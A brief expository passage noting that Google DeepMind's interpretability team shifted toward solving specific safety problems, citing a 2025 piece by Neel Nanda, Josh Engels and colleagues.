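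Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues described moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on them.
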